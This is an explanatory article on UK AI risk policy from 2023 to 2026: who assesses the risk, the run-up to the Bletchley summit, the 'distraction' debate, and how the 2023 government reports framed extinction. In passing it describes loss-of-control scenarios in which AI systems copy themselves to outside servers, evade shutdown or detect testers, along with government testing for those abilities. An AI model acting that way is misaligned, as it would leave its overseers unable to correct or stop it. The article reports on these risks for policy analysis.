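# Political positions and technical assessments of AI risk in UK government policy

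## Who assesses AI risk for the UK government, and what would count as a gap?

Since 2023, British ministers have discussed the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in speeches, press releases and answers to Parliament. Over the same period, government scientists have published findings on what AI systems can do and what harm could follow. Both groups cover much the same dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that people can no longer control. They have not always agreed on how likely these dangers are, how soon they could arise or what the government should do about them.

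A *political position* is what a minister, party or department says in public about AI risk and commits to do about it. A *technical assessment* is a statement by scientists, analysts or testers, based on stated evidence, about what AI systems can do or what harm they could cause. A *gap* is a difference between the two on the same risk.

A single document can contain both a political position and a technical assessment of AI risk. One example is *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led on AI policy until July 2026. In the foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". In a later box on testing priorities, officials wrote more cautiously that there "may be a risk" of human overseers becoming unable to constrain a system's behaviour.

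### Ministers

The prime minister and departmental ministers make policy. They bring bills to Parliament, set budgets, create and close public bodies, and answer to Parliament for the results. On AI risk they mostly produce speeches, strategies and commitments.

Rishi Sunak formed DSIT, the department behind most of the political positions of the period, in 2023, and Andy Burnham dissolved it when he became prime minister in July 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the government's AI testing institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and Cabinet. AI regulation seems to have moved to the enlarged business department, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, a trade-press account. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, holds his post jointly across the two departments, as Raconteur reported in *Does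 Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, and is the first AI minister to attend Cabinet.

Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes its remit as growth and better public services. Apart from the name, it has little in common with the safety taskforce of 2023.

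### Advisers and testers

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who advises the prime minister and Cabinet. It produces evidence reviews and scenarios, including one of the government's October 2023 papers on frontier AI, but it cannot make policy. People do move between advisory and political roles, though. Lord Vallance was chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, later became science minister, and now chairs Burnham's taskforce, reporting directly to the prime minister.

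The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does most of the government's hands-on testing. Sunak traced its origin to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In April 2023 his government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. The OECD, in its register of national AI policies, treats the taskforce as AISI's direct predecessor. By the autumn it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, at the end of the first international AI Safety Summit, ministers put the taskforce "on a permanent footing" as the new institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches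 new AI Safety Institute*.

The taskforce had three jobs: safety research and testing, finding uses for AI in public services, and building up the country's AI capabilities. Only the safety work went to AISI. DSIT kept the other two as "policy functions", so the government formally separated the people who test AI systems from the people who decide what to do about them.

According to The New York Times, AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, published by WSOC-TV. That implies an annual budget of about $80 million for AISI.

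The AI Security Institute tests AI models before and after release, tries to break their safeguards, and studies how to measure and reduce the risks. Its *Our Research Agenda* lists three audiences: policymakers in Britain and allied countries, the international bodies and companies that set technical standards, and the developers whose models it tests. The institute also publishes a periodic survey, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. When DSIT announced the first edition in December 2025, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, it said the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations".

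AISI has no statutory powers. It was set up by a policy paper, not an act of Parliament, which is why a prime minister could move it between departments by announcement. DSIT wrote in 2023 that AISI "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and its researchers do not learn how those companies train them. The position had not changed by October 2026, when Narayan announced further protections against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told ITPro that the protections included "no new regulatory power" and no obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

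AISI has no power over policy, but it can still supply the content of policy, which goes well beyond measuring what models can do. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also served as Keir Starmer's adviser on AI. After Burnham warned MPs about AI on 30 November 2026, 10 Downing Street announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AISI would publish details of new international standards for the G20 countries to discuss.

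The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which answers to the foreign secretary. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the February 2025 announcement of AISI's new name, describes the NCSC as the "national technical authority for cyber security, including AI". It handles nationally significant cyber incidents, which more than doubled in 2025 according to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*. It also publishes guidance, runs a free early-warning service for organisations and forecasts threats. It has said that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The NCSC can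 advise businesses but cannot make the laws that bind them.

Routine government business can involve the work of several of these bodies. In April 2026 ministers sent company leaders an open letter about AI and cyberattacks. *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, by the trade association techUK, discusses the letter alongside AISI's finding that Anthropic's model Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model AISI had tested before. The letter recommended the same precautions as for conventional attacks, including using the NCSC's guidance and warning service.

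### Parliament's committees

Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs or peers who take evidence, question ministers and publish reports with recommendations. They answer to their own House, not to the government, which normally replies to their reports but can reject their recommendations. Their members are politicians who weigh expert evidence, so a committee report is neither a ministerial position nor a technical assessment, though it can be a useful check on both.

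Parliamentary committees were working on AI well before 2023. In 2016 the Commons Science and Technology Committee asked for careful scrutiny of AI systems but wanted further study before regulation, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. In 2018 a Lords committee judged the real risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature" than superintelligent machines, and suggested a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The government hosted one at Bletchley Park four years after that date. The Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other committees, questions the prime minister, and Burnham gave his November 2026 warning to it.

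### Four terms that both sides use

*Frontier AI* is the government's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model that AISI was testing in October 2026. A statement about frontier AI from 2023 therefore refers to much weaker systems than one from 2026. DSIT acknowledged from the start that the term was contested, and allowed AISI to also study narrower systems that could do great harm.

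*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, as when a fraudster asks a chatbot how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. AISI's testers asked models a very similar question to see which would help.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. For example, a system might copy itself onto outside servers and keep working there after its operators try to shut it down. AISI has built 50 tasks that test the skills needed for this kind of self-replication.

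*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

These categories overlap, and the same phrase can refer to different risks. In its founding paper for AISI, the government reported that some experts worry humanity could lose control of advanced systems, with "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". In October 2026 Narayan promised amendments to a cyber security bill to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. That concern was about AI agents breaking into computer systems, and the measures dealt with incident reporting and essential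 services. Treating the two statements as estimates of the same risk would wrongly suggest that they disagree.

### Three meanings of "gap"

People who complain of a gap between politics and science on AI can mean different things. They may mean that ministers and scientists differ in their *estimate* of the same harm, disagreeing about how likely it is or when it will happen. There was a mild case of this when AISI launched in November 2023. The official wording that appeared in Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute* ranged from social harms to "the most unlikely but extreme risk", a vague judgement of likelihood, while DSIT's founding paper of the same month gave no odds for loss of control.

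They may mean a different *emphasis*. On the day of Hubinger's post a party leader asked Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help to keep the country safer. He did not dispute anyone's figure for extinction. He talked about national security, and Hubinger about the survival of the species. (Hubinger works for a company, so this is a contrast with expert opinion and not with the government's own assessment.)

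Or they may mean that everyone accepts the risk but no one acts in proportion to it. Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the development of frontier AI but had not yet done so. More testing could settle a dispute over estimates, but it would do little to close this kind of gap, because the two sides don't disagree about the evidence.

### Comparing two statements

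Four points allow a fair comparison of political and technical texts. *Likelihood* is how probable the harm is, in numbers or in words such as "will" and "could". *Timing* is when it might arrive. *Stated confidence* is how sure the speakers say they are, which is separate from likelihood. For example, a forecaster can give a one-in-ten chance with high confidence, based on years of data, or with low confidence, as little more than a guess. *Proposed remedy* is what the speakers want done.

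In an invented example, a minister says, "AI will soon be able to knock out part of our power grid, and we are agreeing a voluntary code with the companies." Government scientists write, "AI may be able to knock out part of the power grid within five years, though our confidence in this is low. Network operators should have a legal duty to test for this now."

| | Minister | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
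| Likelihood | Certain ("will") | Possible |
| Timing | "Soon", with no date | Within five years |
| Stated confidence | None given | Low |
| Proposed remedy | Voluntary code | Legal duty to test |

The minister sounds more alarmed than the scientists but asks for less action, so it would be incomplete to say only that the minister exaggerates or only that the minister is complacent. They may not disagree about timing, since "soon" could mean five years.

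AISI's remedy cell is often empty because recommending policy is not its job, so an empty cell does not mean that AISI opposes a minister's plan. A speech and a test report published a year apart may also differ only because the models changed in between. In December 2025 DSIT reported that the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it with selected agencies and companies, so a minister who goes further than the published evidence may be exaggerating it or may have seen unpublished evidence.

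Politicians can be more worried about AI than the people assessing its risks, or less worried. Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators", a year after the Lords committee had called such fears out of proportion, but no policy immediately followed. The opposite gap was more common in the late 2010s, when researchers outside government worried about severe harm from future systems while British legislators and regulators concentrated on bias and unfair decisions. A gap in either direction doesn't show who is right, and a politician who is more alarmed than the advisers may turn out to have judged better.

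Three prime ministers have held office over the period:

- Rishi Sunak (Conservative), until July 2024. He formed DSIT and AISI in 2023. Michelle Donelan was his technology secretary.
- Keir Starmer (Labour), July 2024 to July 2026. Peter Kyle and then Liz Kendall were his technology secretaries.
- Andy Burnham (Labour), from 20 July 2026. He abolished DSIT and the post of technology secretary, and gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a place at Cabinet.

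## How did extinction risk reach the top of the government's agenda in 2023?

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government listed existential risk from AI as something for officials to monitor. In November it hosted an international summit where loss of control over AI was one of the two main subjects. In between, scientists, company executives, MPs and peers pressed for more attention to the dangers of advanced AI. Critics said the change served the largest AI companies and drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

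### The March white paper

Michelle Donelan presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament on 29 March. It proposed no new legislation at first, and existing regulators would apply five principles, such as fairness and transparency, within their own fields. Ministers expected to introduce a legal duty for regulators to consider the principles later, unless the scheme worked without one.

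The government put mostly familiar risks first. Officials illustrated them with made-up cases, including deepfake pornography, a credit-scoring tool trained on biased data and an AI assistant that passes on dangerous advice from the internet. Existential risk appeared much later in the document, in a box about a "central risk function" that would track dangers no single regulator covered. Officials planned to use it to monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as AI-related biological risks and existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people on a wide range of mental tasks. They gave no dates or figures for these risks. In the same box, they wrote that a pro-innovation approach involved "tolerating a certain degree of risk".

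In a response published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, a researcher called the passage encouraging and looked forward to advising the government. The passage shows that existential risk was already an official concern, though a minor one, before the better-known events of May.

Others wanted more than monitoring. Around the same time, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. Elon Musk and the British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth both signed it. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in the Commons and argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, dismissed the white paper's approach as "toothless exhortation".

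Ministers had also decided it was too early to regulate foundation models specifically. When they announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, they spoke mainly of building Britain's own capabilities and spreading the use of "safe and reliable" models.

### A meeting, a statement and a new head for the taskforce

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They also discussed voluntary steps the companies might take and international cooperation on safety and regulation. The chief executives agreed to work with the taskforce. Neither side estimated how likely the existential threats were or when they might arise, and the government announced no new legal duty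 for the companies.

Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hayward (2023) reported in the New Statesman article *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* that more than 350 scientists and industry leaders had signed. They included all three of Sunak's visitors and Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely about the risks. The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, so people with very different estimates of the risk could sign it.

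In June, Sunak announced plans for a global AI summit. Policymakers at the time were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

Around the same time, the government appointed Hogarth to lead the taskforce and shifted its work towards safety. Ministers knew his views when they chose him, because he had signed the pause letter, warned in print against a rush to build AGI, and written that regulation might be justified.

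### The scope of the Bletchley summit

In July OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They defined frontier models as large, versatile models that "exceed the capabilities" of the best existing ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to this definition as a moving target that left existing models out of regulation. The government adopted the term in September, when it renamed its taskforce.

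The UK government's definition of frontier AI for the summit was very close to the companies'. Its public guide, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), described frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. The word "match" brought existing systems back in, which partly answered Strait. Officials acknowledged that they had built on definitions from companies and civil society groups. This is some of the clearest evidence of industry influence in the episode, though it concerns vocabulary.

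Officials chose two categories of risk for the summit: misuse, for example in biological attacks and cyberattacks, and loss of control. They said these harms were among the most likely to arise at the frontier and that countries urgently needed to discuss them together. They said misinformation, discrimination and mass automation also mattered, but should be handled by existing international bodies and each country's domestic policy. In Britain, the domestic policy on problems such as biased algorithms was the scheme in the March white paper, which had no new legal force.

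The organisers limited the event to about 100 participants. Donelan met civil society groups beforehand, and the government ran preparatory events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK.

### The wording of the Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the declaration at the summit on 1 November. The text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". In its strongest sentence, the signatories saw the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They described loss of control in drier terms, as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity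 and biotechnology.

They also listed fairness, privacy, bias and transparency, and called all of these issues "critically important". For frontier AI they promised to build shared scientific evidence and to develop policies that "may differ based on national circumstances". Nobody took on a binding duty. (Governments and developers agreed separately to cooperate on voluntary model testing.)

The declaration is a poor guide to what British ministers believed. Sunak's team had wanted China's support, according to Ritchie and colleagues, and a text that many governments must accept is usually milder than some of them would like. Sunak had been more explicit in a speech the week before, warning that humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he called this unlikely.

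The formal agenda therefore covered loss of control and large-scale misuse, either of which could in theory lead to extinction but need not. This distinction mattered less in public discussion. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, judged that the summit had brought long-term risks to the forefront of discussion about AI safety.

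### Did the companies set the agenda?

The AI companies' chief executives discussed existential threats with the prime minister in May 2023, and the government said so publicly. The evidence that they proposed the summit is weaker. Ritchie and colleagues write that the companies argued for Britain to lead one, but cite a press report from 2024, and the joint statement from the May meeting mentions only "possible avenues for international collaboration". The House of Lords committee had suggested a London summit in 2018, but on the ethical use of AI.

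The claim that the executives changed Sunak's mind is an inference from the order of events, which also fits other explanations. ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by early 2023, Hinton's departure from Google had made the news, and parliamentarians were complaining that the white paper was already out of date. Sunak also had political reasons, since he was looking to technology for economic growth and wanted an international role for Britain. Several of these factors may have influenced him, and the joint statement does not show which mattered most.

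People outside the companies also had influence. Academics at CSER had followed the subject from the start, and the man ministers chose to lead the taskforce had publicly called for a pause in the companies' largest projects.

### The objection that extinction was a distraction

Some academics were already objecting before Sunak's meeting. On 15 May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on present problems. They wrote that AI was already causing harm and that experts had been warning about it for years.

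In June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gave two reasons for concern about talk of an all-powerful machine. Such talk encourages countries to race to develop one, which brings the companies investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The editorial called for the British summit to include researchers who study the harms of AI and people from the communities most at risk. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted this passage in *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) and complained that the editors had dismissed the risk from AGI "without engagement".

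By the autumn, critics were objecting to the agenda of the AI Safety Summit. At a Royal Society event on 25 October, Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI said that the focus on frontier models narrowed attention to "a small basket of speculative risks". Gina Neff, who ran a technology research centre at Cambridge, was more worried about new monopolies and who would benefit from them, and said such questions "aren't on the table at the summit". Speakers from Human Rights Watch and the Tech Global Institute raised the employment rights of the workers who label training data. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* describes the event and reports a complaint from Andrew Pakes of the Prospect union that the organisers had excluded workers and trade unions.

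Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, thought the attention given to technology leaders had also distorted the debate about regulation. In The Guardian's *How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business* (2023), she said this attention had helped establish a false choice between protecting consumers and encouraging innovation.

The critics agreed that talk of extinction helped large companies but disagreed about how. Nature's editors expected it to lead to too little regulation, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun expected the wrong kind. In a post quoted in ITPro's *Can the UK's AI Safety Summit succeed?* (2023), he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", or bending the rules to suit established firms. He feared a ban on open AI research that would leave a few companies in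 control.

British policy in 2023 fits neither prediction well. The government passed no frontier AI law that could have shut out the big companies' rivals. LeCun's worry had some basis, because the summit's roundtable chairs recorded "particular concern" in their published summaries (UK government, 2023) about openly released models, which nobody can withdraw once released. Regulation did stay light, as the editors predicted. But ministers had decided against early legislation in March, two months before the Downing Street meeting, so the later talk of extinction cannot have caused that decision, though it may have made it easier to keep. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* pointed out that Sunak was playing up existential risk while keeping a business-friendly approach.

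The complaint about who took part in the summit and what they discussed is better supported. The organisers left bias and job losses off the main agenda and explained why in writing. Ministers told Parliament that the organisers had gathered views from "hundreds of UK stakeholders" beforehand, but giving feedback offers much less influence than attending the summit.

### Price's case for taking unlikely disasters seriously

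The philosopher Huw Price answered Nature's editors in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and again in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). In the second paper, he argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This changes the burden of proof, because a credible case that the risk is not negligible is enough to justify assessing it, while anyone who wants to set it aside needs to be extremely sure that it is negligible.

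Price compared AI with the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers' warnings about its seals. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000, but its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. Price suggested commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a rough minimum standard for a technology that might endanger eight billion people.

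One objection is that the engineers had physical evidence and the people worried about AI have only opinions. Price replied that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. A second objection is that the principle could forbid almost anything if someone imagines a large enough disaster. If a one-in-100 chance of killing seven people deserves attention, then judged by expected deaths alone, so does a roughly one-in-100-billion chance of killing eight billion. Price accepted that this worry is reasonable in general but thought it irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities experts have put forward are "very far from tiny".

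Price's argument is a good answer to anyone who wants governments to stop discussing existential risk, but it is less useful for deciding how much of a summit to spend on it. The March white paper had already applied similar reasoning when it proposed to monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, so his principle is consistent with both that modest plan and the November summit. Price wanted governments to deal with short-term and long-term risks together.

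### Does attention to one risk reduce attention to another?

Critics of the 2023 agenda also claim that concern about extinction comes at the expense of other concerns. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning behind this claim. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, allows executives to dominate policy debates, and leads companies to steer discussion towards the future and politicians to write laws about future systems. Critics conclude that these effects distract from present harms.

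For each effect, the philosophers asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it would lead to distraction. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Executives dominate debates about AI, but they have done so in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down. Politicians also kept working on present harms. California's governor, for example, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The philosophers concluded that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported", but allowed that some trade-offs are possible.

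Most of their evidence is American. They conceded that the British summit emphasised existential risk, and defended that emphasis by comparing the summit to climate summits, which give global warming priority over habitat loss. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because disinformation and the treatment of data workers are international problems too. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

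Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had also called for a pause, thought the dispute was already fading in 2023. He said people worried about existential risk needed those worried about immediate harms as allies if they were to get any safety standards.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether people can worry about both the existential risk from AI and its immediate harms. Their PNAS paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated several possible effects of AI.

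The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the existential headlines. Ratings of what AI is capable of causing use a five-point scale, and the others use a ten-point scale.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 US | 1,500 UK, 1,500 US | 4,800 US |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
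| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The significance results account for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, although the rise was not significant on a ten-point version of the capability question in Study 3. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. Participants in every group of Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

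The one sign of distraction was a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms. It appeared in the only study with British participants, and an entirely American study did not reproduce it. The difference may well be chance, but there is less British evidence than the total of 10,800 participants suggests. All the participants, including the control group, had also lived through a year of public debate about AI and extinction before they took part.

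Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public thought after reading a few headlines, so their experiments provide very little evidence about ministers. A minister's priorities also depend on budgets, parliamentary time, lobbying and the interests of the prime minister. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, draws the same distinction between individuals and institutions. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they don't show whether institutions shifted their agendas, funding, expertise or regulatory attention.

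A newspaper reader can worry about two dangers at once, but the organisers of a two-day summit with about 100 places had to leave out some people and subjects. To find out whether concern about extinction displaced other work in government, researchers would have to compare the staff, money and legislation devoted to problems such as algorithmic bias before and after May 2023. They would also have to estimate what ministers would have done about those problems if nobody had mentioned extinction. The decision in March to rely on existing regulators suggests that ministers might not have done much more.

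## Did the government's 2023 reports tone down the talk of existential threat?

The British government published three papers on AI risk in late October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. In them, officials were more cautious about extinction than the scientists and executives who had signed a one-sentence statement on the risk in May. The officials called the danger disputed, reported that many experts thought it very unlikely, and set out what would have to go wrong for extinction to happen. But they did not dismiss it, and Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, told the public that the papers gave "a stark warning".

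### The three papers

GO-Science prepared the UK government's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) between April and September by reviewing research and consulting more than 50 experts. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and academics in fields from medicine to philosophy. They also included Ben Brooks of Stability AI, who publicly criticised the summit's agenda that same week. GO-Science named eight categories of future risk, including help for malicious users, biased decisions, irreversible dependence on AI, and loss of human control.

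GO-Science wrote five scenarios for 2030 to explore how these risks might develop, and none of them ends in human extinction. Its staff identified five main unknowns, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, then worked with more than 30 experts to find plausible combinations. In one scenario, freely available AI agents cause serious accidents and attacks in the late 2020s. In others, automation causes unemployment, criminals use AI for fraud on a huge scale, or a company launches a product that it calls AGI. In the last, AI disappoints and investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing.

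GO-Science stressed that the scenarios were not predictions. It deliberately left out futures that were mostly happy so that policymakers could test their plans against difficult ones. Every page of the 2023 paper carries the heading "NOT A STATEMENT OF GOVERNMENT POLICY". In April 2025 the government added a fuller version, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, to the web page for the papers.

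UK officials wrote the second paper, *Frontier AI* (2023), to inform discussion at the summit. Ministers also called it *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*. It is mainly a review of published research, with more than 270 footnotes. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computing, but the government said the paper did not represent their views or official policy.

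This discussion paper covers societal harms such as bias and job losses, misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and loss of control. It was written to explain why the government believed AI risk needed more research. Officials acknowledged that some experts considered the risks overstated, but said they had concentrated on the evidence for risks. The paper is therefore closer to a case for more research than to a neutral survey. The "overarching risk" they named was that people might lose trust in AI and so permanently miss its benefits, which is a more commercial concern than extinction.

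The third paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, was published as an annex to the discussion paper. It covers the shortest period, about 18 months, because the technology was changing so quickly. It draws on intelligence assessments, research and expert opinion, but does not specify which judgements rest on which sources, and it excludes military uses. It forecasts that the worst effects by 2025 will come from digital crime, such as hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse images. It also forecasts that political manipulation will become equally serious as AI spreads, and that physical risks will probably rise as companies build AI into infrastructure.

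This third paper gave percentage ranges for its probability terms. "Remote chance" meant 0–5%, "highly unlikely" 10–20%, "unlikely" 25–35% and "almost certain" 95–100%. It did not assess extinction, and it mentioned AGI only once, to note that experts disagreed about whether generative AI was a step towards it.

### The existential-risk claim in four places

GO-Science dealt with existential risk most directly, defining it in its paper as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. It wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from highly capable future systems if people failed to control them or if the systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued objectives in ways their developers did not intend. It immediately added that many experts thought this very unlikely and saw few plausible ways it could happen. Other experts doubted that anyone could independently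 test claims about hypothetical systems, or worried that such claims would distract from more certain risks.

GO-Science then described what an existential threat would require. An AI system would have to gain some control over something important, such as weapons or financial systems, and be able to manipulate it while defeating any countermeasures. There were three proposed routes to this:

- A self-improving system pursues its goal in a harmful way and avoids correction or shutdown.
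- One company gets so far ahead that its model runs several critical systems, which then fail together.
- People gradually hand over critical systems to AI until they depend on technology they don't understand and can't take control back.

Experts also told GO-Science which AI abilities would make a threat more likely: acting autonomously, evading shutdown, cooperating with other AI systems, recognising when testers are watching, and self-improving.

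GO-Science gave no date for any of this. It asked experts when AGI would arrive, and their estimates ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. It listed possible remedies, including making companies report large training runs and carry out safety assessments, but recommended none of them. Most of the experts agreed that some policy intervention would be necessary.

GO-Science wrote in the paper's summary that many experts saw an existential threat as "highly unlikely", which means a 10–20% chance on the scale in the intelligence-based paper. A 10% chance of extinction would be a national emergency, and it is hard to reconcile with the "very low likelihood" in the main text. GO-Science probably did not intend the scale to apply, since it was reporting other people's opinions and gave no figures. But a civil servant who read both papers that day could have formed two very different ideas of the risk.

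The discussion paper covers the same danger under the heading of loss of control. Its main text refers to consequences that could be permanent and catastrophic, but does not contain the words "existential" or "extinction". Officials described two ways of losing control. People might let AI make more and more decisions because it is cheaper or works better, until taking those decisions back becomes too costly. Or AI systems might actively reduce human control, which would require both the tendency and the ability to do so. Officials saw early signs of relevant abilities, such as manipulating people, in existing models, but not enough to pose a significant risk.

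Both reports describe a split among experts and use "however" to introduce the second view, but they present the two sides in opposite order. GO-Science first said that nobody could rule out the threat, then that many experts thought it very unlikely. The UK government discussion paper gives the low estimates first, then says that many experts considered loss of control a real possibility. A reader of the discussion paper is likely to finish the passage more worried than a reader of GO-Science's, although the discussion paper's chapter ends by calling the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

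In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak discussed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime, then said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what some call superintelligence. He quoted the May statement about extinction. He added that this was not something to be "losing sleep over right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders still had to act because the consequences would be so serious and so many leading developers were themselves warning about them.

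His advice about sleep can mean that the danger is unlikely or that it is distant. The words "right now" suggest that it is distant, but neither paper gave a date to support that. The advice was only for the public, since he went on to announce the new safety institute and propose an international panel of experts.

Specialist news outlets were less careful in their headlines. DailyAI's *UK report lists potential AI risks and doomsday scenarios* (2023) had the strongest wording. DecisionMarketing's *Govt paints grim picture of future as AI Summit looms* led with cyberattacks, fraud and fake content within two years, and mentioned that ministers did not regard the work as official policy. CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* also put hacking first, and its headline added that the government would not "rush to regulate". The IET, a professional body for engineers, described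 Sunak in its headline as warning of dangers to society "without regulation", although he had just argued against hurrying to regulate. Four trade and specialist headlines are too few to show how the national press treated the story.

| | GO-Science | Discussion paper | Sunak's speech | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
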